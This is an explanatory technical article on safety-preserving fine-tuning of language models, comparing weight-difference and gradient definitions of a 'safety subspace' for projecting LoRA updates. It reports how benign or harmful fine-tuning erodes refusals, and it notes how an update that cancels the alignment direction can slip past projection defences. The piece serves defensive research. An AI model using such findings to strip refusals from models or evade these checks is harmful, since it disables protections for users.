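# How to define the safety subspace for adapter projection: weight differences, gradients or activations

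## What is a safety subspace, and why does it matter how it is defined?

A safety subspace is a set of directions in a language model's weights or activations that researchers take to be responsible for the model's safe behaviour, above all its refusal of harmful requests. It matters most in fine-tuning, because people who adapt a chat model to their own task often weaken its refusals without meaning to. One family of defences tries to prevent this by splitting the change in weights into a part that lies along the safety subspace and a part that does not, then discarding one of the two. The split is simple to compute, but deciding which directions make up the subspace is much harder, and published methods variously derive them from weight differences, gradients or activations.

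### Checkpoints, adapters and lost refusals

Developers usually build a chat model in two stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces the base checkpoint (a checkpoint is a saved copy of all the weights), which can continue text but has not been trained to answer or decline questions. Instruction and safety training then turn it into the aligned checkpoint, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Many developers of open models publish both.

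A user who wants the aligned model to write database queries or summarise dialogues trains it further on examples. A common cheap way to do this is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Much of a language model consists of weight matrices, and each matrix W₀ turns an input vector x of d_in numbers into an output vector of d_out numbers. LoRA leaves W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices beside it, B with shape d_out × r and A with shape r × d_in, so that the layer computes

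h = W₀x + BAx.

The product BA is the adapter update, ΔW. It has the same shape as W₀ but at most r independent directions, where the rank r is often 8 or 32. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, the user trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the aligned model. Afterwards, the user can add ΔW to W₀ and run the merged model with no extra computation. ΔW contains every change that training made to the model, wanted or unwanted.

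Fine-tuning can undo safety training even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass over Alpaca, a general-purpose set of instructions and answers, with the officially recommended settings. The share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled outright rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. For OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Deliberate attacks needed far less data. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for under $0.20, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

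Newer models have the same problem. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, and the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. This run retrained every weight, and rather harshly, since the model's score on MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) also fell by nearly 14 points. With LoRA, the same 100 examples did not raise the share, which was 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct changed less, going from 7.3% to 9.1% after LoRA on 5,000 examples. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a hosted model, on a database-query task and measured a rise from 0% to 12.4%.

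Benign fine-tuning can also raise refusal rates. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey with experiments of its own, includes a case in which benign LoRA training raised the refusal rate of a small Llama model from 82% to 95%. A defence should therefore get credit for preserving refusals only if it beats plain LoRA on the same data.

Lost refusals also come back easily. After the 100-example fine-tuning, Guo and colleagues needed ten safety examples to return the models to 0%. Results like this suggest that benign fine-tuning disturbs only a small part of the model. The hope behind the safety subspace is that this part can be located and protected.

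### Projection, with numbers

In three-dimensional space, any line or plane through the origin is a subspace. We can describe a subspace with a matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The orthogonal projector onto the subspace is P = UUᵀ. Multiplying a vector by P gives the part of the vector that lies in the subspace. Multiplying it by I − P, where I is the identity matrix, gives the remainder, which is perpendicular to the subspace.

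The columns of U often come from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's directions by how much of its size they account for. Let V be the weight difference, the aligned weights minus the base weights for one matrix. Its SVD is V = UΣRᵀ, where the columns of U are directions in the layer's output, the columns of R are directions in its input, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values in descending order. The first k columns of U span a k-dimensional subspace.

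A toy layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a V with rows (6, −0.8) and (8, 0.6). Its SVD gives the output directions u₁ = (0.6, 0.8), with singular value 10, and u₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), with singular value 1. The squared singular values sum to V's squared Frobenius norm, so u₁ accounts for 100/101 of it. Keeping only u₁ gives a P with rows (0.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64).

Now let a user train a rank-one adapter with B = (2, 1) as a column and A = (1, 1) as a row. The update ΔW has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), which means that it can push the layer's output only along the line of (2, 1). Projection splits that push:

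P(2, 1) = (1.2, 1.6)  and  (I − P)(2, 1) = (0.8, −0.6).

Inside projection keeps (1.2, 1.6) and discards (0.8, −0.6), while outside projection does the reverse. By squared length, 80% of this update lies inside the subspace, so the choice of projection substantially changes the resulting update.

Published methods for protecting safety use the subspace in opposite ways. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the part of the adapter update that lies inside the subspace V, on the assumption that V captures the direction of alignment training and that movement along it is safe. *SaLoRA* (Li, Si and colleagues, 2025) keeps the part outside the subspace, on the assumption that the subspace holds features an adapter must not disturb.

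Projection treats a direction and its opposite the same way. Inside projection would keep an output change of (−6, −8) just as it would keep (6, 8), even though (−6, −8) exactly cancels what alignment training did to the layer's response to the input (1, 0). Projection also becomes useless if U contains too many directions. With both u₁ and u₂ in U, P is the identity matrix, so inside projection keeps every update whole and outside projection deletes every update.

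### What the layer writes and what it reads

A projector can multiply the matrix ΔW from either side. Multiplying from the left gives PΔW = (PB)A, which restricts what the adapter can add to the layer's output. The example so far has used this output-side projection. Multiplying from the right gives ΔWP = B(AP), which restricts what the adapter can use from the layer's input. This input-side projection needs directions in input space. In the toy case, the SVD of V supplies one, the top column of R, which is (1, 0).

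| Version of the update | Rows of the matrix | Output change for input (1, 0) | Output change for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | (2, 2), (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Inside, output side | (1.2, 1.2), (1.6, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Outside, output side | (0.8, 0.8), (−0.6, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Inside, input side | (2, 0), (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Outside, input side | (0, 2), (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

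Suppose the layer receives the input (1, 0) when the prompt is harmful. Outside projection on the input side then keeps the layer's response to that prompt identical to the aligned model's, while the input (0, 1) still gets the adapter's full effect. With outside projection on the output side, the adapter still changes the output for the harmful prompt, but never along u₁. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA both project on the output side. GuardSpace (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*) projects on the input side.

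The toy case favors the input-side projection because the harmful and ordinary inputs are perpendicular. If ordinary inputs were (1, 0.1), the same projection would remove ten elevenths of the adapter's effect on them.

### What a useful subspace has to do

A useful safety subspace contains the changes that alter safety (coverage) and leaves out the changes that serve ordinary tasks (specificity). With outside projection, poor coverage lets harmful changes through, and poor specificity removes what the user wanted the model to learn. *GuardSpace* formulates the goal as a constrained optimisation that minimises the loss on the user's task while keeping the model's response to every harmful prompt within a small distance ε of the aligned model's response. *CSULoRA* (2026), which presents a method for correcting adapters after training, acknowledges that a subspace built from the weight difference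 is a proxy that may be incomplete (poor coverage) or entangled with learning unrelated to safety (poor specificity).

Inside projection fits these demands badly. With a subspace of perfect coverage and specificity, it would discard all of the task learning and keep only the changes that alter safety, which is the opposite of the goal. A method of this kind therefore has to use a subspace broad enough to keep the task learning, or project only some of the layers, as Safe LoRA does. As a result, a subspace that works well for one kind of projection may fail for the other. Whether any linear subspace can have both coverage and specificity is disputed. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) argues that none of the candidates it tested has both.

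Candidate safety subspaces come from three sources. The weight difference, aligned weights minus base weights, needs no data but requires a second, less safe checkpoint to subtract. The gradients of a safety or refusal loss, computed on harmful requests with refusals as the target answers, show which small weight changes would affect refusal most. The activations, the vectors that enter or leave a layer while the model processes harmful prompts, sometimes contrasted with those from harmless prompts, show which directions the model uses when processing harmful requests. These sources need not give the same subspace, and the projection formula can be applied to any subspace, including a random one.

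### How researchers keep score

The most common safety measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse. Despite the name, the requests are often plain questions rather than attacks. A harmfulness score is a judge model's rating of each response. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses from 1, a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, full compliance. They also reported the share of responses that scored 5, which is the figure given above for their models. The GuardSpace paper uses "harmful score" for a percentage, so 3.6 may be very good in that paper but alarming on the 1-to-5 scale.

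Task accuracy measures what the user gains from the fine-tuning. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it is the share of final answers that are correct. For summaries, papers usually use ROUGE instead, which measures word overlap with a reference text.

The quickest way to compute ASR is to search each response for phrases like "I'm sorry" and count the attack as successful if none appears. Hsu and colleagues computed theirs this way, alongside GPT-4 ratings. This keyword check makes mistakes in both directions. Qi and colleagues compared it with their GPT-4 judge on GPT-3.5 Turbo after one epoch of fine-tuning on Alpaca. The keyword check flagged 44.6% of responses as harmful, while the judge gave 31.8% the top harmfulness score. In one case, the user asked for an article linking vaccines to autism, the model wrote one finding no link, and the keyword check counted it as harmful. In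 another, the model gave instructions for smuggling drugs onto a flight, and the check counted the response as a refusal because it contained "illegal".

Keyword checks for refusal work less well on reasoning models. Qwen 3 opens its reasoning with "Okay" whether or not it goes on to refuse, and *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that simple checks cannot detect the refusal within the first thousand tokens (word fragments). The paper's evaluation used two judge models, which agreed with each other 84% of the time. The paper also describes responses that no refusal measure handles well. For example, a small Llama model, asked for help hacking a bank, wrote a script that only prints jokes, so the model complied but its answer was harmless.

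ASR figures from different papers rarely match, even on the same test. In the one-shot study, Zhang and colleagues measured an ASR of 7.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after fine-tuning on GSM8K. Guo and colleagues measured 75.4% on the same set of harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples. The training data, training settings and judge all differed. A lower ASR can also mean that the model has become less capable. When Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca for five passes instead of one, the share of fully harmful responses dropped from 31.8% to 23.0%, probably, they suggested, because overfitting had made the model worse at answering harmful requests too.

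## How is a safety subspace built from the aligned-minus-base weight difference?

Building a safety subspace takes the least computation when it starts from the weight difference V = W_aligned − W_base, which is the total change that instruction and safety training made to the weights. Safe LoRA popularised this approach in 2024, and several later methods also start from V. They differ in how they turn V, a full-sized matrix, into a set of directions. Safe LoRA gives two formulas for this step. The one that looks more rigorous should have no effect, and the one behind the main results is not a projection.

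### Safe LoRA step by step

Hsu and colleagues apply Safe LoRA after ordinary LoRA training has ended, one weight matrix at a time. In their experiments the adapters sit on two matrices per layer, the ones that compute the queries and the values for attention, so a 32-layer model has 64 adapted matrices. (The paper calls each of these matrices a layer.)

For each one they compute V, and from V a square matrix that multiplies the adapter update ΔW from the left. There are two versions:

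Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ  (exact)

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F  (fast)

Here ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. Ĉ is the standard projector onto the column space of V, the set of all output changes that V can produce. Ĉ is slow to compute because it requires a matrix inverse. On an H100 GPU, computing Ĉ took 2.17 seconds and computing C took 0.0086 seconds, so Hsu and colleagues offer C as an approximation of Ĉ.

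They then measure how much the multiplication changes the direction of the update, using the cosine similarity

cos(ΔW, CΔW) = ⟨ΔW, CΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖_F ‖CΔW‖_F),

where ⟨·,·⟩ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry and sums the products. For a true orthogonal projector, the square of this cosine is the share of the update's squared size that lies inside the subspace. The update in the earlier toy layer, with 80% inside, would score 0.89.

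If the cosine falls below a threshold τ, Safe LoRA replaces ΔW with CΔW by replacing the adapter's B with CB. Otherwise it leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that deviation from V is the root cause of lost refusals, but they expect projection to reduce task performance, so they project only the matrices that deviate most. Instead of setting τ, users can project the K matrices with the lowest cosines.

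A threshold that suits one model may have almost no effect on another. Hsu and colleagues used τ = 0.35 for Llama-2-7B-Chat. *CSULoRA* reports that 0.35 selected so few matrices in the newer models it tested that the result barely differed from plain LoRA, so it used 0.5, the default in Safe LoRA's released code.

### The 2024 results

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned models on three datasets. PureBad consists of 100 harmful examples. Dialog Summary consists of 1,000 dialogues with summaries, to which they added the 100 PureBad examples. They used Alpaca with no harmful examples added. They scored summaries with ROUGE and the other models with MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10.

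| Model and fine-tuning data | ASR before fine-tuning | ASR after LoRA | ASR after Safe LoRA | Task score, LoRA → Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, PureBad | 3.0% | 95.8% | 3.0% | MT-Bench 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dialog Summary | 3.0% | 45.5% | 8.8% | ROUGE 50.7 → 49.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 3.0% | 86.7% | 6.7% | MT-Bench 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, PureBad | 7.3% | 94.9% | 6.4% | MT-Bench 5.85 → 5.05 |
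| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dialog Summary | 6.4% | 20.6% | 10.3% | ROUGE 49.4 → 49.0 |
| Gemma, Dialog Summary | 2.1% | 93.3% | 32.4% | ROUGE 50.0 → 46.5 |

On Llama-2, the Dialog Summary result required changing only 7 of the 64 matrices, about 11%. Llama-3 needed about 35%, which Hsu and colleagues attribute to its weaker alignment: V reflects less safety training, so it is a less effective guide. Gemma did worst, with almost a third of harmful requests still succeeding and a loss of 3.5 ROUGE points on the summaries. All of these models are now old, and the ASR comes from a keyword check. On Alpaca, the plain LoRA model had an ASR of 86.7% but an average harmfulness score of only 2.25 out of 5, so many of the responses counted as successful attacks were probably harmless.

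The number of projected matrices also depended on the data. Hsu and colleagues projected 7 matrices when 10% of the mixture was harmful, 18 at 30%, 34 at 50%, and all of them on PureBad. ASR after Safe LoRA stayed low across the three mixtures, at about 9% to 12%, but a company that lets customers upload training data would have to guess the harmful share before choosing how many matrices to project. The individual figures are also noisy. Undefended Llama-2 has an ASR of 45.5% in the main Dialog Summary results but 18.2% in the 10% mixture, which appears to be the same setting.

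### Why the exact projector should change nothing

In Llama-2-7B the query and value matrices are square, 4,096 by 4,096. For a square V, the inverse in Ĉ exists only if V has full rank, and in that case the formula collapses:

V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ = I.

So Ĉ is either undefined or the identity matrix. If V has full row rank, its column space is the whole output space, as in the earlier toy layer with both directions in U. Every update would then get a cosine of exactly 1, so no threshold below 1 would select any matrix for projection.

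Llama-3-8B's value matrices are 1,024 by 4,096, so VᵀV never has an inverse. A pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only where it is nonzero, makes the formula computable, but the result is again the identity if V has full row rank. Ĉ is guaranteed to have directions to remove only when the matrix has more outputs than inputs.

V almost certainly has full rank in practice. Training that updates every entry of a weight matrix over thousands of steps leaves no singular value at exactly zero, and rounding in the stored weights would make any remaining zeros nonzero. Many of the singular values may be tiny, but the column space includes every direction with a nonzero singular value, whether that value is 0.000001 or 1.

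Hsu and colleagues report that after PureBad fine-tuning of Llama-2, the harmfulness score was 4.66 with plain LoRA, 1.18 with the approximate projection Ĉ and 1.055 with the exact projection C. If C were the identity matrix, the score would have stayed at 4.66.

Part of this conflict goes away once we check which formula produced the scores. The overview figure in the Safe LoRA paper defines the operator as VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, and the PureBad scores in the main results, 1.055 for harmfulness and 6.34 on MT-Bench, come from the fast version. The figure of 1.18 for the exact version still needs an explanation. The likeliest one is numerical, though this is a conjecture. Forming VᵀV squares the ratio between V's largest and smallest singular values, and 32-bit arithmetic carries only about seven digits, so pseudoinverse software discards directions below a cutoff. A common default is the matrix size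 times the rounding unit, which for a 4,096-column VᵀV is about 0.0005 of its largest singular value. This drops every direction of V whose singular value is below 2.2% of the largest. If something like this happened, Ĉ was a true projector onto V's stronger directions, with the subspace determined by the software's rounding cutoff.

### What the fast version does

The singular value decomposition V = UΣRᵀ gives VVᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, so C multiplies the part of the update along each output direction uᵢ by σᵢ²/‖V‖_F. C is not a projector, because a projector would multiply each part by 1 or 0, and applying it twice would be the same as applying it once.

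Let V = diag(0.3, 0.1), a 2 × 2 matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and let the adapter push the layer's output along (1, 1). The Frobenius norm is √(0.09 + 0.01) ≈ 0.316, so

C(1, 1) = (0.09/0.316, 0.01/0.316) ≈ (0.285, 0.032).

The cosine between this and (1, 1) is 0.78. The exact projector would have returned (1, 1) untouched.

If V is ten times larger, diag(3, 1), the fast version gives (2.85, 0.32). The cosine of this result with (1, 1) is still 0.78, because only the length has changed, but the result is now twice as long as the original update rather than a fifth as long. The threshold τ therefore determines which matrices to correct, but not how strong the correction is. Dividing by ‖V‖_F² instead would remove the dependence on scale, since both versions of V would then give (0.9, 0.1).

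The factor σᵢ²/‖V‖_F never exceeds σᵢ, so if V's largest singular value is below 1, C shrinks every part of every update. In a hypothetical case where V has a Frobenius norm of 4 spread evenly over 4,096 directions, each singular value is 0.0625. C then multiplies the whole update by about 0.001, which effectively deletes the adapter from that matrix.

The PureBad results look as if the projection simply deleted the fine-tuning. Safe LoRA projected every adapted matrix, and the resulting Llama-2 model scored 1.055 for harmfulness, 3.03% for ASR and 6.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 1.058, 3.03% and 6.31 for the untouched chat model. When Hsu and colleagues retrained all the weights on PureBad instead of an adapter and then applied C to the change, ASR was again 3.03%. Undoing the fine-tuning would produce nearly the same scores, and since PureBad contains no useful task, the test cannot show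 whether the projection removes only the harmful part of the update or all of it. The Dialog Summary runs are more informative because the model kept its new skill, but 57 of its 64 adapters were left unchanged.

A matrix can fail the cosine test because alignment training changed it along relatively few directions, regardless of the user's data. If V's magnitude is spread evenly over k of the d output directions, an update unrelated to V has a cosine of about √(k/d). For k = 500 and d = 4,096 this is 0.35, which is also the threshold used on Llama-2.

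### Using the difference only to choose layers

If Safe LoRA mostly works by removing adapters, then removing them outright should work too. Ao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, tested something close to this. Their method, SPLoRA, forms V and the exact projector P as Safe LoRA does, with a pseudoinverse, but uses P only for measuring. For each adapted matrix it computes the distance between the update and its projection,

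d = ‖ΔW − PΔW‖_F,

and converts it to a score called E-DIEM by subtracting the mean distance over all adapted matrices and multiplying by a scale factor based on the spread of the distances. It then deletes the adapter from the ten matrices with the highest scores. The subtraction and the scale factor are the same for every matrix, so as the formula stands E-DIEM ranks the matrices exactly as the plain distance d would.

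Distance and cosine can pick different matrices, because doubling an adapter doubles d but doesn't change the cosine. Ao and colleagues found that Safe LoRA's cosine mostly flagged the first and last layers of Llama-2, while d flagged layers throughout the network. Their P must also have differed from the identity, or every distance would have been zero.

They then tried a variant that picks the same ten matrices but replaces each update with its projected version instead of deleting it. After fine-tuning on Dialog Summary plus PureBad, the results were:

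| Model | ASR, plain LoRA | ASR, ten adapters deleted | ASR, ten adapters projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.3% | 6.9% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.5% | 5.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5% | 8.9% | 9.1% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 70.5% | 25.6% | 29.7% |

The two variants' ROUGE scores differed by less than one point on every model. The components that the projection kept inside V's subspace did little for safety or for the task, at least in these ten matrices. This is better evidence that lost refusals depend on a few matrices than that V contains the right directions within them. Deleting more adapters did not always improve safety, however. Deleting twenty from Llama-2 gave an ASR of 8.6%, worse than deleting ten, although more deletion should bring the model closer to its untouched state at 5.2%. The difference is small and may be noise.

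### A subspace has no sign

Inside projection can keep an update that undoes alignment, because projection ignores sign. In the extreme case, ΔW = −V turns the aligned weights back into W_base. The exact projector returns −V unchanged, because the columns of −V all lie in V's column space. The fast version also keeps it. For V = diag(0.3, 0.1), the update −V has a cosine of 0.96, far above any threshold in use. A low-rank adapter cannot equal a full-rank −V, but it can cancel V's strongest direction with the update −σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ (where r₁ is the matching input direction), which has a cosine of exactly 1.

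Hsu and colleagues treat the projector's range as the safety subspace because they assume that weight space is well structured, so that subtracting the unaligned weights from the aligned ones extracts a "safety-related vector", V. This rationale describes a single direction in the 16.8-million-dimensional space of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. But the formula Ĉ multiplies from the left, so it projects onto V's column space, which can be the entire output space.

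A better justification would be empirical. If fine-tuning that damages safety rarely moves along −V, the missing sign matters little in practice. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of this kind. It calls V the alignment direction and compares it with the weight changes from fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on 10 to 500 harmful examples. The cosine between the two averaged 0.00063, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, and the paper concludes that harmful updates lie almost entirely outside the alignment direction. It also measures safety as the model's weights move along different directions. Safety held up under large steps along V but fell quickly with small steps in the harmful direction, a shape the paper calls a "narrow safety basin".

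AsFT turns this into a penalty during training. The user minimises

L = L_task + λ‖(I − P)ΔW‖,

where P is the same inverse-based projector, λ is 1 by default, and the second term grows with the part of the update that lies outside the alignment direction. In a test on news classification with Llama-2-7B-Chat, where 10% of the 1,000 training examples were harmful, the share of unsafe responses dropped from 17.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 4.0%, with accuracy at 84.3% in both cases. With 20% harmful examples it dropped from 46.8% to 6.0%, and accuracy lost one point.

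The method clearly does something useful, but it is hard to credit the alignment direction. If we read P as a left-multiplying matrix built from a full-rank V, then I − P is zero and so is the penalty. If we read V as one long vector, which fits the cosine measurements better, the penalty covers all but one of the 16.8 million dimensions in each matrix, so it is nearly the same as a penalty on ‖ΔW‖ that doesn't use V.

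The cosines are also inconclusive. Two unrelated directions in a space of 16.8 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/4,096, or 0.00024, so a value of 0.00063 for harmful updates is not far from chance. The value for random directions is odd because it is about 35 times too large for independent random draws of that size. Near-orthogonality to V would distinguish harmful updates from harmless ones only if the harmless ones were less orthogonal.

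### Keeping only the strongest directions

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, start from the same difference but reach nearly the opposite view of how fine-tuning damages safety. They hypothesize that it counteracts V's strongest directions, moving the weights along −V where V is largest. If they are right, Safe LoRA's inside projection preserves the movement it should block.

They define the safety subspace as the span of U_k, the first k columns of U in V's singular value decomposition, so the projector is U_kU_kᵀ. This avoids the rank problem by excluding the weak directions that make V full rank. They choose the smallest k for which adding only the top k directions of V to every matrix of the base model brings ASR within one percentage point of the fully aligned model's. For a Llama-2-7B model this gave k = 6, out of 4,096 directions in an attention matrix.

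The most direct evidence that a small part of V carries safety is that six directions per matrix are enough to restore refusals. But Perin and colleagues got this result on a base model they aligned themselves, not on Meta's chat model. They used DPO, a preference-training method, on 65,600 examples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless answers. Their V therefore reflects one fairly narrow training run, whereas the V of a released chat model reflects everything its developer did after pretraining.

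One test of whether fine-tuning erodes the subspace computes R_align, the share of V's Frobenius norm that lies in its top k directions, and R_ft, the share of V + ΔW that lies in those same directions. In the experiments, the ratio R_ft/R_align was always below 1, and models with lower ratios tended to lose more safety after training on GSM8K. But the ratio can fall even when fine-tuning doesn't counteract V. With V = diag(0.3, 0.1) and k = 1, R_align is 0.3/0.316 = 0.95. An update of −0.2 in the strong direction gives V + ΔW = diag(0.1, 0.1) and R_ft = 0.71. An update of +0.2 in the weak direction gives diag(0.3, 0.3) and the same R_ft, although the safety direction is intact. A lower ratio therefore shows that the top directions make up a smaller share of the total change, but not whether fine-tuning reversed them.

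The case for the subspace rests more firmly on what happened when Perin and colleagues strengthened it. Before anyone fine-tunes the model, LoX adds an extra dose of the top directions:

W_LoX = W_base + V + α U_kU_kᵀV.

With α = 1.25, the six strongest directions end up 2.25 times as large as alignment training left them. This step respects sign, unlike a projection, because it adds V's own components and never their opposites. (Perin and colleagues note that a negative α would weaken safety.) On the Llama-2 model the results were:

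| Fine-tuning data | ASR without LoX | ASR with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math problems) | 11% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 52% | 7% |
| Identity shifting (an obedient persona) | 84.3% | 42.3% |
| PureBad | 63% | 9% |

GSM8K accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the benefit depends on the model. After Alpaca fine-tuning, Mistral-7B models improved by only three points, and a Llama-2 model aligned on 22,500 examples became less safe under the identity-shifting attack, with ASR rising from 69.3% to 81.3%.

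Varying k supports choosing a small subspace. Perin and colleagues got the best results with k = 6 on Alpaca, at every α they tried, and with k = 100 on identity shifting, where the ASR was 7.3%. When they amplified all of V instead of only its top directions, the model produced nonsense at a smaller α, which they attribute to noise in the weak directions. This fits the argument about the exact projector, in which the same weak directions turn Ĉ into the identity.

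LoX's subspace suits outside projection, since inside projection onto six output directions would discard almost all of what the user trained.

The disagreement between *LoX* and *AsFT* over where the damage lies could in principle come from how it is measured. A cosine sums over the whole matrix, so movement against V in the top directions could cancel movement with V in other directions and leave the total near zero. Measuring the signed component of an update along each of V's top directions, separately for harmful and benign data, would show which paper is right.

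### Both sides, and a softer correction

The constructions so far use only V's output directions, but *CSULoRA* also uses its input directions. For each matrix, it takes as many of V's leading singular directions as it needs to account for 95% of V's squared Frobenius norm, then forms a projector P_L from the output directions and P_R from the input directions. This may take only a few directions if V's singular values fall off quickly, but it takes nearly all of them if the values are nearly equal, and the projectors then approach the identity again.

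The two projectors split an adapter update into four blocks. One block, P_LΔWP_R, is inside the subspace on both sides. Two blocks are inside on one side only, and the last is outside on both. CSULoRA keeps the fully inside block whole and multiplies each of the others by

γ = 1/(1 + λ), with λ = E/(E_in + 0.05 E_total),

where E is the squared size of the block in question, E_in that of the fully inside block and E_total that of the whole update. The factor γ is the exact solution to an optimisation problem that tries to stay close to the original update while penalising the size of the three outer blocks.

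The toy layer from the previous section shows how it behaves. There, V's first output direction and first input direction account for 99% of its squared size, so CSULoRA keeps one of each. The update with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) splits as follows:

| Block | Squared size | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|
| Inside on both sides | 4 | 100% |
| Inside on the output side only | 4 | 53% |
| Inside on the input side only | 1 | 82% |
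| Outside on both sides | 1 | 82% |

The block completely outside the subspace keeps more of its original size than one that is half inside, because the shrinkage depends on a block's size, not on how far outside the subspace it lies. In a real model, the inside block may be tiny and the outside block large, which makes the correction severe. Every block still keeps at least 1/21 of its original size, or about 5%, because λ cannot exceed 1/0.05 = 20.

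Scaling the blocks separately can also double the rank of the update, so CSULoRA ends with a truncated singular value decomposition that restores the adapter's original rank. This makes the reconstruction somewhat less accurate but keeps the adapter's shape unchanged. The scaling factors no longer depend on the scale of the adapter or of V, which fixes the main defect of Safe LoRA's fast version. *CSULoRA* reports lower ASR than Safe LoRA on both models it tested.

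The sign problem remains. An adapter that cancels V's strongest direction, −σ₁u₁r₁ᵀ, falls entirely in the block that CSULoRA keeps whole.

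## How is a safety subspace built from gradients of a safety or refusal loss?

A method that uses the weight difference V assumes that most of what alignment training changed concerns safety. A gradient is tied more directly to refusal behaviour because it is computed from a loss that is low when the model refuses harmful requests. But it describes the model only at one setting of its weights and for particular examples.

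### The loss and the first-order argument

Take a harmful request x and a refusal y made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ. The usual safety loss is the negative log-likelihood of the refusal,

L = −log p(y | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁),

which is small when the model would write that refusal with high probability. For one weight matrix W, the gradient G = ∂L/∂W is a matrix of the same shape. For a small update ΔW,

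L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩.

If ⟨G, ΔW⟩ is zero, the update leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Gradient-based protection therefore removes the part of the update that overlaps with G, which should preserve the refusal.

There is more than one way to remove it. In the toy layer, let G have the rows (3, 0) and (4, 0). The adapter update with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) gives ⟨G, ΔW⟩ = 10, so it raises the loss. Subtracting 0.4G from the update brings the product to zero and leaves the rows (0.8, 2) and (−0.6, 1). Outside projection on the output side, using G's output direction (0.6, 0.8), also brings the product to zero, but leaves the rows (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.6). Unlike the subtraction, the projection also changes the layer's response to the input (0, 1), where G is zero.

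For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, subtracting a multiple of G from BA removes one of the update's 16.8 million dimensions, while projecting out a single output direction removes 4,096. The projection also blocks updates that would damage other refusals by pushing the output in the same direction from different inputs. It keeps the adapter at its original rank, whereas subtracting a multiple of G can raise the rank.

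### Large steps and models that already refuse

The first-order approximation leaves out a term that depends on the curvature of the loss and grows with the square of the update's size. A finished adapter is the sum of many training steps, so projecting it after training applies a formula meant for small steps to a large one.

A more basic problem is that a well-aligned model is already near the minimum of L, so its gradient is small. The derivative of the loss with respect to the model's score for the correct next token is p − 1, where p is the probability the model gives that token. If fine-tuning has damaged the model and p is 0.02, the derivative is −0.98. If the model already refuses and p is 0.98, it is −0.02, about fifty times smaller. The remaining gradient may mostly reflect a difference in wording, such as whether a refusal should open with "Sorry" or "I can't". Singular value spectra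 and cosines don't show that the gradient is small, because they don't depend on the size of G.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, work out the limiting case, in which the model's probabilities match the ideal responses exactly. The average gradient is then zero, and every update passes the first-order test. For a change Δθ in the weights, written as one long vector, the loss of safety is approximately

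½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over the model's own responses, and g is the gradient for one response. Two responses with gradients +1 and −1 in some direction have an average gradient of 0 but an average square of 1. F can therefore pick out sensitive directions that the average gradient misses.

### One refusal and its singular values

The most striking claims for a gradient subspace come from the one-shot study by Zhang and colleagues, who repair damaged models instead of protecting them. They train a fine-tuned model for ten epochs on a single example, which pairs the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a two-sentence refusal. In models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, this lowered the ASR from 95.5% to 0.0% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 98.5% to 16.4% for Mistral-7B, and from 98.8% to 10.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. All three final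 rates were below those measured before any fine-tuning (1.5%, 23.6% and 12.1%). Scores on benign tasks fell by at most 0.3 points.

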